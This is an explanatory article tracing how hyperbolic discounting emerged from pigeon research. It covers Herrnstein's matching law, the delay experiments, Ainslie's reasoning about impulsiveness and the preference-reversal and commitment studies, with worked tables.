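# How hyperbolic discounting came out of pigeon experiments: the matching law, self-control studies and Mazur's curve

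## What is hyperbolic discounting, and what did Herrnstein's pigeons have to do with it?

Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in how animals and people value delayed rewards. A reward loses much of its value in the first moments of delay and the rest more and more slowly. Psychologists study the pattern by offering a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. For example, a hungry pigeon can have 2 seconds at a tray of grain now, or 6 seconds after a 10-second wait. Its choice depends on how much value the larger meal loses over those 10 seconds.

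A discount function puts a number on that loss. It gives the present value V of a reward from its amount A and its delay D. In exponential discounting the function is

V = A·exp(−kD)

and in hyperbolic discounting it is

V = A/(1 + kD).

The constant k sets how steeply value falls, and an experimenter must estimate it separately for each curve and each animal. Under the exponential, value falls by the same proportion with each additional second of delay. Under the hyperbola, the proportional rate of decline at delay D is k/(1 + kD), which shrinks as D grows. The table shows how delay reduces the value of a 100-unit reward when k is 0.1 per second for the exponential and 0.2 per second for the hyperbola, values chosen only for illustration.

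| Delay (seconds) | Exponential value | Loss over the last 5 seconds | Hyperbolic value | Loss over the last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | – |
| 5 | 60.7 | 39% | 50.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 36.8 | 39% | 33.3 | 33% |
| 15 | 22.3 | 39% | 25.0 | 25% |
| 20 | 13.5 | 39% | 20.0 | 20% |

The hyperbola is lower than the exponential at first, but by 15 seconds it is higher. With these numbers, 6 seconds of delayed grain are worth 2.2 seconds of immediate grain under the exponential, so the pigeon waits. Under the hyperbola they are worth exactly 2, so the pigeon should choose both options equally often. We can't tell the two curves apart from one such choice, because a slightly different k would shift either answer. The shape matters when the delays change, because if k and the amounts stay fixed, adding the same time to both delays can reverse a preference under the hyperbola but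 never under the exponential.

The hyperbola eventually came out of an experiment that did not study delay. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency of Reinforcement* (1961), Richard Herrnstein gave pigeons at Harvard two sources of the same food and varied only how often each source delivered it. The experiment produced a rule of proportion for choice and a way to measure how strongly a pigeon preferred one source to the other. Later experimenters applied both to delay.

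### Two keys and a clock

The apparatus is a box with a small disc on the wall, called a key, and an opening below it. When a peck closes the switch behind the key, a solenoid can bring a tray of grain into the opening for about four seconds. American Scientist's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* explains that giving a hungry pigeon food just once, straight after a peck, makes it peck faster. Psychologists therefore call the food reinforcement. With two keys side by side, the share of pecks on each measures the pigeon's preference.

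That measure is only interesting if the bird has a reason to use both keys, which depends on the reward schedule. Suppose each peck on the left key is rewarded with a fixed probability, and each peck on the right with a lower one. The bird does best by pecking only the left key. Pigeons in such experiments do tend to settle on one side, so their measured preference is all or nothing.

Herrnstein used variable-interval schedules instead. A clock makes food available after an unpredictable interval with a fixed average, and the next peck collects it. Pecking faster hardly speeds up the food. Uncollected food stays available, so the longer a pigeon has gone without pecking the poorer key, the more likely it is that grain is waiting there. An occasional visit is therefore sensible even when the other key is much richer, as *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands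 on Neural Computation* points out for these paired schedules in general.

Howard Rachlin and colleagues simulated this on a computer in 1976. James Mazur, whose 1987 equation for the discount curve came out of the pigeon work, describes the simulation in his textbook chapter *Choice*. One simulated key delivered food every 30 seconds on average, and the other every 120. A bird that stayed on the better key would collect about 120 meals an hour, and one that stayed on the worse key about 30. A bird that divided its pecks could collect most of the meals from both keys, and the total was highest when 80% of pecks went to the better key.

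### The 1961 experiment

Herrnstein used three adult male White Carneaux pigeons that had never been in an experiment, and kept them at 80% of their free-feeding weight. The left key was always red and the right key white, and they were 4.5 inches apart. Each reward was 4 seconds of access to grain. The birds learned to peck both keys in two training sessions, in which a peck produced food only if the previous food had come from the other key. After that, each key had its own variable-interval schedule, and getting food from one key did not affect the other's schedule.

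Herrnstein varied how the food was split between the two schedules in each pair, but together they always offered it once every 1.5 minutes on average, or 40 times an hour.

| Average intervals on the two keys (minutes) | Meals per hour on offer | Richer key's share | Birds tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 and 20 | 50% | 055, 231, 641 |
| 2.25 and 4.5 | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% | 055, 231, 641 |
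| 1.8 and 9 | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% | 055, 231 |
| 1.5 and no food | 40 and 0 | 100% | 055, 231 |

One further rule turned out to matter a good deal. For most of the experiment, no peck could produce food during the first 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. This changeover delay meant that a pigeon needed at least two pecks in a row on the same key before it could eat. (It is a penalty for switching, and should not be confused with the delay D in a discount function. Food still came as soon as a peck had earned it.)

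Sessions ran for 60 meals, about an hour and a half, and a bird usually spent between 34 and 45 sessions on a pair of schedules with the changeover delay in force. Herrnstein pooled the last five sessions of each condition and plotted the left key's share of pecks against its share of food. The points fell close to the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. The largest departure was about 8%, and the errors showed no regular pattern. This is the matching law:

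B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

where B1 and B2 are the pecks on the two keys and R1 and R2 are the reinforcements the bird obtains from them. Take the condition with 2.25 minutes on the left and 4.5 on the right. In a session of 60 meals about 40 come from the left, so R1/(R1 + R2) = 40/60, or two thirds. The birds made roughly 100 pecks per meal, and the law puts about 4,000 of every 6,000 on the left key. Mazur reports that they did place about two thirds of their pecks there.

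Pigeons 055 and 231 supplied six points each, over the whole range of splits. When the left key gave them only about 15% of their food, they gave it about 15% of their pecks. Pigeon 641 supplied only two points, from the two mildest splits. The evidence for the law comes from nine of the 14 points, because the other five were easy to match. Three of those five came from equal schedules, where any bird without a favourite side would split its pecks evenly, and two came from conditions in which one key gave no food.

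Those nine could have come out differently. If the schedules had rewarded nearly every peck, each key's share of the pecks would have equaled its share of the food by arithmetic, as Herrnstein pointed out in *On the Law of Effect* (1970). But at 100 pecks per meal, a bird that got half its food from each key could have made anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5% of its pecks on the left one.

The changeover delay is a more serious worry. Without it, two of the birds got about 66% of their food from the left key but made only 50% (bird 055) and 56% (bird 641) of their pecks there. Herrnstein never tested pigeon 231 on unequal schedules without the delay. His explanation was that the first peck after a switch sometimes produced food, which reinforced switching itself, and a bird that keeps switching keys will even out its counts. That is plausible, but matching still appeared only after he added a penalty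 of his own choosing. In 1967, Shull and Pliskoff tested whether the delay had to be 1.5 seconds. They used rats, with electrical stimulation of the brain in place of food, and varied the delay from 0 to 20 seconds. Matching appeared once the delay passed a certain minimum and held over the rest of the range, so the exact length seems not to matter much above that minimum.

The birds may simply have been getting as much food as they could. In Rachlin's simulation, matching also yielded the most food, so Herrnstein's data cannot show whether the birds were matching or maximising. In 1981 Mazur built an experiment to separate the two. A single clock assigned each meal at random to a red or a green key, then stopped until the bird collected it. The best policy was to switch often and peck both keys equally, because that kept the clock running. Mazur then replaced 90% of the red key's meals with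 3 seconds of darkness. The best policy was unchanged, but the pigeons moved 86% of their pecks to green, which now supplied about 92% of the food, and lost about 29% of the meals they could have had. In other conditions they lost three quarters or more. Losses this large make it unlikely that the pigeons were maximising.

### Amount of food, and the law of effect

If pecks follow the frequency of food, they might follow its quantity too. Catania (1963), in *Concurrent performances*, varied how long the grain stayed available, from 3 to 6 seconds. With one key, the change made no difference to the rate of pecking. With two keys on independent variable-interval schedules, the rate of pecking was directly proportional to the duration. The matching law then takes the same form with amounts in place of rates:

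B1/(B1 + B2) = A1/(A1 + A2)

The evidence for this version is less consistent than the evidence for the original. Mazur cites Catania's result as a case where it was accurate, but notes that other studies of amount found substantial departures from it in both directions.

Why would a pigeon ignore a doubled meal when it has one key but respond to it when it has two? In 1961 Herrnstein had supposed that the birds treated the keys independently, pecking each one at a rate equal to its food rate times the same constant. The constant cancels when the rates are converted to shares, so each key's share of the pecks matches its share of the food. But he saw that this was too simple, because in single-key experiments pecking rises with food and then levels off.

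His 1970 paper offered a repair. The law of effect is the old principle that the consequences of an action strengthen or weaken it, and Herrnstein wanted it as an equation. He proposed that the rate of any response depends on its reinforcement relative to all the reinforcement in the situation:

B1 = k·R1/(R1 + R2 + R0)

Here k is the highest rate of pecking the bird would reach (it is unrelated to the k in a discount function), and R0 is whatever the bird gets from everything else it does, such as scratching or looking around. B2 follows the same equation, so when B1 is divided by B1 + B2, k and the denominator cancel, leaving the matching law. In the 1961 experiment R1 + R2 was always 40 an hour, so the denominator never changed, and pecking on each key had to look proportional to the food from that key.

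With one key, R2 drops out of the equation. If R0 is worth 9 meals an hour, doubling the food from 40 to 80 meals an hour raises pecking only from 82% to 90% of its maximum. Assuming that doubling the size of a meal has the same effect as doubling the rate, this is close to Catania's finding that meal size made little difference on a single key. Catania's second experiment was a harder test of the equation. One key delivered food 20 times an hour throughout, while the rate on the other rose from zero to 40. With k at 75 pecks a minute and R0 at 9 meals an hour, pecking on the unchanged key should fall from about 52 a minute to about 22, and Catania's birds did slow down along roughly that curve.

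The single-key form, B = k·R/(R + R0), is called Herrnstein's hyperbola in papers such as *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat*. It relates the rate of responding to the rate of food and doesn't include delay, so it is not the hyperbolic discounting curve, despite the similar name. Baum and Grace (2020), in *Matching theory and induction explain operant performance*, accept the general framework but argue that R0 cannot be a constant, because food itself sets off some of the other activities that compete with pecking.

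### Where matching fails

In 1974 William Baum sorted the known departures from matching into three kinds. Undermatching, the commonest, means that the animal's split is closer to even than the split of food, as when a key that supplies 80% of the food gets 60% of the pecks. Overmatching is the opposite, and Baum later produced it by making pigeons walk round a barrier and over a hurdle to change keys. Bias is a steady lean towards one side or colour whatever the food does. A modified law covers all of them:

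B1/B2 = b·(R1/R2)^s

In strict matching, b and s both equal 1. Bias moves b away from 1, and undermatching means s is below 1. Without the changeover delay, Herrnstein's pigeon 641 got food in a ratio of about 1.9 to 1 and pecked in a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, which gives an s of roughly 0.36 if the bird had no bias. With the delay, s was close to 1.

Two extra constants make the law easier to fit and harder to refute, and they weaken any claim that pigeons match exactly. The rule of proportion still holds well for the rate of food under the right schedules, but less reliably for its amount. Delay was an obvious next variable, and Chung and Herrnstein tested it in 1967. Suppose both keys deliver the same amount of grain equally often, but the grain comes 4 seconds after the peck on one and 8 seconds after it on the other. Immediacy, the reciprocal of delay, is then 1/4 against 1/8, or two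 to one. If pigeons match immediacy, the bird should give two thirds of its pecks to the key with the shorter delay.

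## How did the contrast between exponential and hyperbolic curves arise?

Psychologists in 1967 had little reason to expect pigeons to match immediacy, because the formula they already had for delay, from the learning theorist Clark Hull, was exponential.

### The exponential that came first

Hull worked at Yale and wanted a theory of behaviour built like a branch of physics, from numbered postulates with equations attached. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943) he proposed that the tendency to respond weakens exponentially as the reward comes later, and he fitted the curve to results that Anderson had obtained with rats. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, wrote the law as

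J = 10^(−jt)

where t is the delay and j is a constant. This is exp(−kD) in another notation, with k equal to about 2.3 times j. To get the strength of a learned response, Hull multiplied J by several other factors, including the animal's drive, the strength of its habit and a term K that rises with the weight of the food. K times J is very close to the exponential discount function, A·exp(−kD). The main difference is that K levels off as the meal gets bigger, while A does not.

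When Hull's theory lacked a law, he found such an equation by searching the literature for an experiment in which only the relevant factor varied, plotting the results and fitting a curve. He admitted that such data were usually "defective in one way or another". He did not treat the delay law as final, and wrote in a footnote that he expected to derive it one day from other postulates, including one in which the trace of a stimulus fades as a power function of time. Immediacy, 1/D, is also a power function of delay, so the law he hoped to derive might well not have been exponential.

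Shin-Ho Chung's 1965 experiment with pigeons then seemed to confirm the exponential. Food from one key came immediately after the peck, and food from the other came after a delay. As Chung lengthened the delay, the share of pecks on the delayed key fell along a negative exponential.

### The 1967 experiment

Chung and Herrnstein gave six pigeons a choice between two keys, both of which delivered food after a delay. Each key ran on a variable-interval schedule that made food available once a minute on average, so the keys differed only in how long the bird waited after a successful peck. On the standard key, the wait was always 8 seconds for four birds and 16 seconds for the other two. On the other key, the experimenters varied it from 1 to 30 seconds.

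Call the standard delay S and the varied delay D. If the birds match immediacy, the share of pecks on the varied key should be

(1/D)/(1/D + 1/S) = S/(S + D).

For delays of 8 seconds and 1 second, the prediction is 8/9, or 0.89. The table compares this prediction with the results at the shortest and longest delays. It also includes a column for exponential discounting as an illustration, though Chung and Herrnstein did not draw that curve.

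| Standard delay (seconds) | Varied delay (seconds) | Share on varied key, matching | Share on varied key, exponential | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The matching law's predictions are within two percentage points of the results for the birds with the 16-second standard. For the other four birds, the predictions are 6 or 7 points too high at both ends of the range, which a slight bias towards the standard key would explain.

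Matching and exponential discounting can't both be right, because they predict different preferences. Under matching, preference depends only on the ratio of the delays, so a pigeon choosing between delays of 1 and 2 seconds should make two thirds of its pecks on the key with the shorter delay, and the same should hold for delays of 10 and 20 seconds. If preference instead follows exponential discounting, it depends only on the difference between the delays. With a discount rate k of 0.11 per second and pecks proportional to value, the key with the shorter delay should get 53% of the pecks in the first case and 75% in the second.

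Yet both can fit these results, because an exponential has constants to adjust. The exponential column in the table is never more than 2 points off, but it uses two constants chosen to suit the four results, a k of 0.11 and a steady lean of 2.2 to 1 towards the varied key. The matching column uses none. The lean is suspicious because it means that with equal delays the birds would give 69% of their pecks to the varied key, for no obvious reason.

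Chung and Herrnstein leaned towards matching partly because it needed no free parameters and partly because they thought the pattern of the deviations favoured it. But they said that their data did not exclude the exponential, and they never used the word "hyperbolic". The hyperbolic curve was a by-product of extending the matching law from the frequency of food to its immediacy.

They still had to deal with Chung's earlier results. On one of his keys the food was nominally immediate, and the reciprocal of a zero delay is infinite. A bird that matched immediacy would never touch the other key, but Chung's birds did. Chung and Herrnstein therefore substituted a delay of 1.6 seconds for the nominal zero. The predicted share on the delayed key becomes 1.6/(1.6 + D), or about 17% when D is 8 seconds. A short gap is realistic, since the bird has to get from the key to the grain. But the 1.6 seconds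 does the work of a free parameter, so for these data matching loses the advantage that Chung and Herrnstein had claimed for it. (Mazur's later equation avoids the infinity by adding 1 to kD in the denominator.)

The exponential also remained a candidate. In a pigeon experiment published in 1970, pecks on either of two keys led to blackouts of equal length. Grain followed every blackout on the delayed key, while on the other key the birds had to peck for their grain, which never came after a blackout. The share of pecks on the delayed key was closer to Chung's exponential than to the matching law's prediction.

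### Does only the ratio count?

In 1978 Ben Williams and Edmund Fantino reanalysed the 1967 data and found that preference for the shorter delay depended on the absolute size of the delays as well as their ratio, and was stronger when the delays were longer. In the table above, the pairs 8 against 1 and 16 against 2 are both eight to one, but the quicker key got 82% of the pecks with the first pair and 91% with the second. These two figures fit this finding, but they are weak evidence on their own because they come from different birds.

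If Williams and Fantino were right, value cannot be proportional to 1/D, but it could still follow the later hyperbola, A/(1 + kD), in which the added 1 matters a great deal at short delays and hardly at all at long ones. With k at 0.2 and one delay eight times the other, the hyperbola predicts that the quicker key will get 68% of the pecks when the delays are 1 and 8 seconds, and 75% when they are 2 and 16. As the delays grow, its share climbs towards 89%, which strict matching predicts at every delay. An exponential also predicts a rise, because the difference between the delays is growing, but towards 100%. So the reanalysis counted against the reciprocal without favouring the exponential over the hyperbola.

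Later experimenters mostly tested this with a two-stage procedure called concurrent chains. In the first stage, the pigeon pecks at two keys on variable-interval schedules. A successful peck starts the second stage, in which the bird waits out that key's delay and then eats. The share of first-stage pecks on each key measures the bird's preference between the two delayed meals. In *Varying initial-link and terminal-link durations in concurrent-chains schedules*, Mazur kept one delay at three times the other and lengthened both. The share of pecks on the key with the shorter delay rose along a curve, as a model built on hyperbolic value predicted. The effect that Williams and Fantino reported therefore also appeared in birds other than those from 1967.

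In 1980, Green and Snyderman ran a tougher test in *Choice Between Rewards Differing in Amount and Delay* by varying amount as well. Pigeons chose between 2 seconds of access to grain after a shorter delay and 6 seconds after a longer one. The ratio of the delays was held at 6:1, 3:1 or 3:2 while their absolute lengths changed. If pigeons match both amount and immediacy, their preference for the larger meal should stay the same as long as the ratio does.

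| Ratio of delays | Share for the larger, later meal if only ratios count | What happened as both delays grew |
|---|---|---|
| 6:1 | 33% | Preference for it fell |
| 3:1 | 50% | Preference for it fell |
| 3:2 | 67% | Preference for it rose |

Preferences varied at all three delay ratios, so the rule that only the ratio counts fails here too. The 3:2 result is also hard to reconcile with either discount function. Under both functions, the larger meal is worth three times the smaller one when the delays are close to zero. As the delays grow in a 3:2 ratio, that advantage shrinks towards two to one under the hyperbola and eventually disappears under the exponential. If pecks follow value, both functions therefore predict that preference for the larger meal will fall, but it rose.

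One plausible explanation is that longer delays strengthen whatever preference the birds already have. The birds lean towards the smaller meal at 6:1 and the larger at 3:2, so longer delays would shift their choices in opposite directions. The 3:1 result also fits if delay affects the birds' choices slightly more than amount does. Contextual-choice theory, which Mazur's three-to-one results also supported, predicts this strengthening because the second stage counts for more as it gets longer relative to the first. If this explanation is right, the share of pecks depends on the timing of the whole procedure as well as the value of the two meals, so researchers can't read a discount function directly from it.

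### The economists' exponential

Economists had their own exponential model, which did not come from experiments on rats. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed that people add up the satisfactions they expect over time, weighting each by δ^D, where D is the delay and δ is a number slightly below 1. This is again exp(−kD), with k = −ln δ. The model became standard in economics, and its appeal was mainly mathematical. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007), in *Intertemporal Choice*, name its simplicity and generality as its great strengths. They also point out, as Samuelson himself did, that people who discount in this way always keep their resolutions unless they learn something new.

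In 1956 Robert Strotz asked what happens if the discount curve is not exponential. Imagine that a man makes the best plan he can for spending a fixed sum of money, and a year later does the same with what is left. If he discounts exponentially, the second plan continues the first. *Four Days Later in Cincinnati* illustrates Strotz's model with a series of such plans, each optimal on the day it is made. According to Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Strotz saw that any other function makes preferences inconsistent over time, and that people must then deal strategically with their own foreseeable changes of mind. Alfred Marshall had noticed much earlier that poor people bought coal and alcohol in small amounts, even though keeping a stock at home would have been cheaper. Strotz's argument gives a reason for this behaviour, since having no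 stock at home limits how much a person can drink that night.

Strotz did not commit himself to a particular function, but he did draw a curve. *Specious Reward* (Ainslie, 1975) emphasized its shape, which was steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. Exponential curves also have this shape, so the drawing alone is weak evidence that the curve was hyperbolic. A hyperbola differs from an exponential in the proportion of value lost per unit of delay, which is hard to judge by eye.

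### Ainslie's step from pecks to value

By the mid-1970s, economists had an argument that any discount curve except the exponential would make people change their minds, and pigeon researchers had evidence for one such curve. George Ainslie, then at Harvard, combined the two in *Specious Reward*. The paper is about why people impulsively choose the poorer of two options when it is close at hand, even though they preferred the better one from a distance. Ainslie found that earlier writers had mostly named the problem without explaining it. Economists had called it improvidence or a defect of will, and Freud and his followers had described a contest between pleasure and reality without saying what decides the outcome.

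A discount curve could supply the missing rule, but the evidence for the pigeons' curve came from animals that spread thousands of pecks over two keys. A person deciding whether to have another drink makes one choice. Ainslie had to get from the first situation to the second. Ainslie (2015) describes the step cautiously: matching "suggested" that a single delayed reward might also have a value inversely proportional to its delay. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

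1. On variable-interval schedules, pigeons divide their pecks in proportion to amount and immediacy.
2. They divide their pecks in proportion to the value of what each key offers, so value is proportional to A/D.
3. A reward keeps that value when a single peck decides between two rewards, and the animal takes the one that is worth more.

The third premise has to change the rule of choice, because a pigeon has a reason to visit the poorer key on variable-interval schedules but not in a single choice. A bird that can have the same meal after 4 seconds or after 8 gains nothing by taking the slower one a third of the time. At most, the ranking of the two rewards carries over. Ainslie and Herrnstein later tested single choices in *Preference Reversal* (1981), and their pigeons came to choose one option on most or all trials.

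The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a bird's share of pecks does not show how much more it values one option than another. If pecks were proportional to the square of value, the 1967 results would mean that value is inversely proportional to the square root of delay, as in A/√D. A/D and A/√D both fit the same pecks and favor the shorter delay when meals are equal, but they can make opposite predictions about self-control when meals differ. Suppose a bird chooses between 2 seconds of grain after a 2-second wait and 6 seconds of grain after a 10-second wait. Under A/D, the smaller meal is worth 1 and the larger 0.6, so the bird should take the smaller. Under A/√D, they are worth 1.4 and 1.9, so it should wait.

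Experiments on amount could rule out the possibility that pecks are proportional to the square of value. If they were, a doubled meal should attract four times the pecks, but Catania's birds gave it only about twice as many. This result isn't decisive because matching holds less firmly for amount than for frequency, so the inference from pecks to value depends on the less reliable part of the matching evidence. The inference also assumes that value is the reciprocal of delay, which gives immediate food an infinite value and which Williams and Fantino would soon undermine.

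Ainslie's inference was a good hypothesis, but the pecking data did not establish it. His explanation of impulsiveness can hold even if the exact formula is considerably wrong, because it needs only a curve whose proportional rate of decline shrinks with delay. Experimenters could test it directly with single choices between a smaller, sooner meal and a larger, later one, without assuming anything about how pecks measure value.

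Berns and colleagues call Ainslie's research the first serious challenge to economists' exponential model. *Measuring Time Preferences*, by Ericson, Laibson and White, reports that almost all economists still used that model in the early 1980s. Most behavioural economists later settled on David Laibson's "quasi-hyperbolic" compromise, which keeps exponential discounting but applies one extra cut in value to every reward that isn't immediate.

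## Why does the curve's shape make preferences reverse, and did pigeons reverse theirs?

In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds of grain immediately and 4 seconds of grain after a 4-second wait. The birds always took the smaller meal. Suppose we add T seconds to both delays, so that the smaller meal comes after T seconds and the larger one after T + 4 seconds. The discount function determines whether the birds should change their choice.

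Under an exponential curve, the smaller meal is worth 2·exp(−kT) and the larger one 4·exp(−k(T + 4)). The ratio of the larger meal's value to the smaller's is 2·exp(−4k), which doesn't contain T. If k is above about 0.17 per second, this ratio is below 1 and the bird should take the smaller meal, whether T is a second or an hour. As T grows, both meals lose the same proportion of their value, so their order stays the same.

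Under a hyperbola with k = 1, the values are 2/(1 + T) and 4/(5 + T), and their ratio changes with T. The last column of the table gives the ratio for an exponential with k = 0.3.

| Added time T (seconds) | Smaller meal, hyperbola | Larger meal, hyperbola | Larger ÷ smaller, hyperbola | Larger ÷ smaller, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
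| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 1.62 | 0.60 |

The first added second halves the value of the smaller meal, which was immediate, but reduces the value of the larger meal, which was already 4 seconds away, by only a sixth. The two values are equal at T = 3, and beyond that the bird should wait for the larger meal. Psychologists call this switch preference reversal. With other values of k, the switch comes at T = 4 − 1/k, so a bird with a k below 0.25 should prefer the larger meal from the start, and no bird should need more than 4 added seconds to reverse.

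Curves other than hyperbolas can produce reversals, but the proportional rate at which value declines must fall with delay. As T grows, the smaller meal loses value at the rate for a delay of T, and the larger meal at the rate for a delay of T + 4. If the rate falls with delay, the smaller meal loses value proportionally faster, so preference shifts towards the larger one. If the rate rose with delay, preference would shift the other way, and a bird could choose the larger meal when both were close but the smaller one when both were distant.

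### Pigeons that gave up an option

Rachlin and Green looked for the reversal by putting another decision, Choice X, before the choice between the two meals, which they called Choice Y. One key in Choice X led, after T seconds, to Choice Y. The other led, after the same T seconds, to the larger delayed meal alone. The only difference was that the second key removed the option of the smaller meal.

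When T was small, the pigeons chose the key that led to Choice Y and then took the smaller meal, but when T was large, they chose the key that led only to the larger meal. An exponential discounter with a single k would not do this, because if it preferred the smaller meal at Choice Y, it would also prefer it T seconds earlier. Rachlin and Green suggested that the pigeons' behaviour was a prototype of self-control and compared it to everyday commitments, in which a person makes an early choice that rules out a later one. They did not treat the reversal as evidence for a particular formula, since several models of choice at the time predicted it.

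Ainslie had already found pigeons that committed themselves to waiting for a larger meal. His experiment first appeared in Rachlin's 1970 textbook, *Introduction to Modern Behaviorism*, according to Ainslie's *Annotated Bibliography*, and he reported it in detail in 1974. The pigeons got a small meal immediately if they pecked a lit key, or a larger meal later if they didn't. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then added a key of a different colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the small meal from becoming available. Three of his ten birds consistently pecked this key.

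However, Ainslie's three pigeons might have pecked the early key simply because it lit up before a meal. A hungry pigeon will peck a lit key that regularly comes before food, even if pecking has no effect. In 1969 Williams and Williams found that pigeons kept pecking even when each peck cancelled the food.

In his control condition, the early key still came on, but pecking it no longer removed the later option, and the birds did not peck it. Their early pecks therefore depended on what pecking did, and it is unlikely that the three birds simply pecked at everything.

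The control did not, however, test why the birds pecked the later key. A bird that pecks it on 95% of trials may prefer the small meal. Or it may prefer the larger meal throughout but be unable to stop itself pecking at a light that signals food. In that case, the early peck protects the bird from something like a reflex, and its preference never reverses. An exponential discounter with the same reflex would have just as good a reason to peck early.

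Lopatto and Lewis (1985), in *Contributions of Elicitation to Measures of Self-Control*, studied this problem with the same kind of choice between pecking and not pecking. In part of their experiment, a peck cancelled the bird's delayed meal and brought nothing in return, so pecking there could not show a preference for a smaller, sooner meal. They also used a tone instead of a lit key as the signal, which is a sensible comparison because a tone gives the bird no light to peck at. Rachlin and Green's design is less exposed to the problem because their pigeons had to peck a key to get either meal.

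Seven of Ainslie's ten birds never learned to use the early key. Perhaps they never connected pecking it with a meal that came later, or perhaps the key came on too late in the trial for their preferences to have reversed. The experiment shows only that some pigeons can learn to commit themselves.

### Does commitment require foresight?

The discount curve can explain why a pigeon removes its own option without assuming that the bird expects to be tempted. A person who leaves their wallet at home to avoid buying drinks does expect this. Over many trials, one key in Choice X has led to a small meal after T seconds, and the other to a large meal after T + 4. If the bird values each key by the meal that has usually followed it, it is comparing 2/(1 + T) with 4/(5 + T), as before. Picoeconomics, Ainslie's online overview of his theory, likewise argues that because the birds "presumably have no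 insight into their impulsiveness", their choice must depend on the relative strength of the two rewards at the earlier time.

*Don't Let Me Do That!*, a review of models of precommitment, uses a similar framework for both animals and computer simulations. It assumes that the agent assigns a value to each possible outcome and is more likely to choose outcomes with higher values. The agent can do this without picturing its future self.

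Foresight could even keep a pigeon from committing itself to the larger meal. A pigeon that looks ahead from Choice X, prefers the larger meal, and assumes it will still prefer it at Choice Y has no reason to commit, because it expects to take the larger meal anyway. Looking ahead helps only if the bird also predicts its own change of preference. A bird that repeats whatever has worked will commit without predicting anything. A pigeon that committed itself before ever experiencing the result of not doing so would be evidence of foresight. Ainslie's three birds don't provide that evidence, because they had to learn to peck the early key.

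Rats show a mirror image of the effect with foot shocks. According to *Picoeconomics*, they will accept a smaller, sooner shock to prevent a larger, later one, but only if the smaller shock is also some time away. When the smaller shock is imminent, they avoid it and get the larger one.

In the experiments described so far, the pigeons could not undo a commitment. In 1995, Siegel and Rachlin tested a looser kind, which they called soft commitment. When a single peck decided between a smaller, sooner meal and a larger, later one, their pigeons mostly took the smaller. When the choice required 31 pecks and only the last one counted, the birds got the larger meal much more often. They tended to start on the key for the larger meal and stay there, although they could switch at any time.

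The hyperbola explains why the pigeons began these runs by pecking for the larger meal, since both meals were some way off with 30 pecks still to make. But it also predicts that they would switch to the smaller meal just before the last peck, when they were in the same position as a bird that needs only one peck. Something else kept them going, most likely the momentum of a run already under way. This looks like a form of self-control, but the pigeons need not have planned it.

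Green and Rachlin (1996), in *Commitment using punishment*, left the smaller, sooner meal available but attached a penalty to it. They first adjusted the conditions until their pigeons preferred the smaller, sooner meal to the larger, later one, but preferred the larger meal to the smaller one followed by a long blackout. The birds then chose between two keys. One led to a choice between the two meals, and the other led to the same choice, except that a blackout would follow the smaller meal. As the delay between choosing a key and choosing a meal grew, the pigeons increasingly preferred the key with the penalty.

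The penalty could help the birds only by deterring them from taking the smaller meal a few seconds later. They still occasionally took the smaller meal and then sat through the blackout. Here too the birds could have learned from experience which first key more often led to the larger meal, so the experiment is not evidence of foresight either. But it is closer than the earlier designs to the commitments people usually make, which they can break if they accept a penalty.

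### The direct test

In the commitment experiments, experimenters had to infer a reversal from the birds' choice of key at an earlier stage. Ainslie and Herrnstein's *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement* (1981) tested for one directly, with single choices and the same meals as Rachlin and Green. Six pigeons chose between a green key on the left and a white key on the right. A peck on green brought 2 seconds of grain after D seconds, and a peck on white brought 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds. D varied from 0.01 to 12 seconds, but the gap between the two meals was always 4 seconds.

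Every trial lasted 60 seconds whichever key the bird pecked, so a bird that took the quick meal could not get to the next trial any sooner. Over 40 trials, a bird would get 160 seconds of grain if it always chose white and 80 if it always chose green. The experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months, or about 46 sessions for each delay. Ainslie and Herrnstein moved to a new delay only when all six birds' choices had settled, and they analysed the last ten sessions at each delay.

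All six birds started at D = 0.01 and preferred the smaller meal, forgoing much of the grain they could have had. Birds 1, 2 and 3 then went through delays of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 seconds and returned to 0.01. Birds 4, 5 and 6 went straight to 12 seconds and came back down through the same steps. All six reversed their preference, choosing the larger meal on most or all trials at the longer delays.

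At the longer delays, the birds clearly preferred the larger meal. If the delays had merely made them indifferent, they would have divided their choices about evenly. Rats have since shown the same pattern with both food and water. As the time added to both delays rose from 0 to 25 seconds, all the rats switched to the larger reward, except one in the water phase.

When D returned to 0.01, four of the pigeons went back to the smaller meal on virtually all trials, but birds 2 and 5 chose the larger one every time. The change in delay is the only good explanation for the four pigeons' choices, because their preference followed it in both directions. Something other than the delay was affecting birds 2 and 5 by the end, and it may have contributed to their first switch as well.

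Training is one possible explanation. Mazur and Logue had reported in 1978 that pigeons become more willing to wait if the experimenter starts with long delays to both meals and very gradually shortens the delay to the smaller one. Bird 5 had roughly this experience as the delay came down from 12 seconds. But bird 2 went from 12 seconds to 0.01 seconds in a single step, so gradual training cannot explain both cases. Habit could explain both, since each bird had spent months getting most of its grain from the white key.

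The white key was also always on the right and always led to the larger meal, so the birds could have had a fixed liking for its colour or position. At long delays both meals are worth little, so even a weak liking for one key might decide the choice. But all six birds would have needed to share that liking, and the reversals in Rachlin and Green's experiment and in rats make this explanation unlikely.

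### From reversal back to the curve

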